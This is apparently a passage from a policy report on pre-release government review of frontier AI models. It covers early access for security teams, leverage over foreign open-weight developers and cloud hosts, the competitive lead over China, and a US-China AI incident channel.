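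It is reasonable to plan a rule on leading companies around a four-month lag, but the rule should still be useful if the lag is only two months.

### Using the adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argued that governments can't keep AI capabilities scarce for long and should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. On this view, a rule that covers only a few companies can succeed even though others will eventually catch up.

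A review before release can use up the buffer or extend it. Suppose a company finishes a model with a new hacking skill on day 0, and a comparable open model appears four months (122 days) later.

| Arrangement | Security teams get the model | The public gets the model | A comparable open model appears | Security teams' head start on the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 122 | 122 days |
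| 60-day review without early access | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 122 | 62 days |
| 60-day review with early access | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 122 | 122 days |
| 60-day review with early access, where rivals need the public model to catch up | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 182 | 182 days |

If security teams can repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, about 24% are left after 62 days and 6% after 122. A review that keeps the model from everyone could therefore leave the public worse protected against the open model than no review would. Giving security teams early access avoids this problem and also gives them 60 days before attackers can try to get around the hosted version's safeguards.

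The last row applies if rivals learn mainly by training on the released model's answers, in which case the review delays them too. The review doesn't delay rivals that reach the capability on their own.

A shorter lag makes early access more important. If the open model appeared after 64 days, a 60-day review without early access would leave security teams four days to make repairs, with about 91% of the flaws unrepaired. Even the full four months is too short for some threats. A software company can often send out a repair within days, but developing and producing a new vaccine usually takes much longer.

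### Developers in other countries

A government can make testing a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does. Demis Hassabis wants any American test to cover frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". But TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part.

The threat of losing a market is strongest against a company that earns a lot there. Open models are popular with American developers but bring in much less money than closed ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those came from China. Tom's Hardware cites a finding that closed providers took 96% of the revenue there from May to September 2025. The two figures come from different years, but they suggest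 that a sales ban would cost an open developer less revenue than its popularity implies.

Governments have more influence over the companies that host these models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running them requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, so most people use the model through a cloud service. A government could forbid cloud companies under its jurisdiction from hosting models that have not passed a test. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence already requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, though it exempts companies that use the model only internally.

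Such a ban would reduce ordinary use of an untested model, but it would not cover free downloads. A criminal group could rent computers in another country, and a foreign intelligence service could use its own. Neither needs the developer's permission or a payment that a bank could block. Smaller open models are even easier to run privately, though they are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top-scoring model.

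### Does review hand the lead to rivals?

Opponents of strict rules point to China's progress. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that when Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard in July, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation. If American companies have to wait and Chinese ones don't, customers may switch to models that no American agency has tested. The country could then lose sales without becoming any safer. The newest results strengthen this argument. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

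Supporters of review reply that it delays a release by weeks and that a company can keep working in the meantime. During a 60-day review, it can still use the finished model internally and train the next one. If every release moves back by 60 days but development continues at the same pace, a 122-day lead in releases shrinks to 62 days and stays there. But if a company could not start training its next model until the regulator had approved the last one, each review would shorten the lead by another 60 days, and two would use up nearly all of it.

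This reply is convincing for short reviews but weaker when rivals are close behind. If rivals are 64 days behind, a 30-day review would cut the lead in releases to 34 days, and a 60-day review would cut it to four. Neither review would affect the lead in what companies can do internally, which may matter more for national security than who releases first, although the release date matters more to a company that depends on sales.

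An agreement with China would reduce the conflict between safety and competition, but the two sides hold very different positions. The founder of Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technical barriers, according to TechCentral. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for an international forum led by the United States.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported that month. The next exchange is due by November. Such a channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked systems in the other, because officials could quickly establish whether the attack was deliberate. It would not require either country to test a model before release or to keep its weights private.
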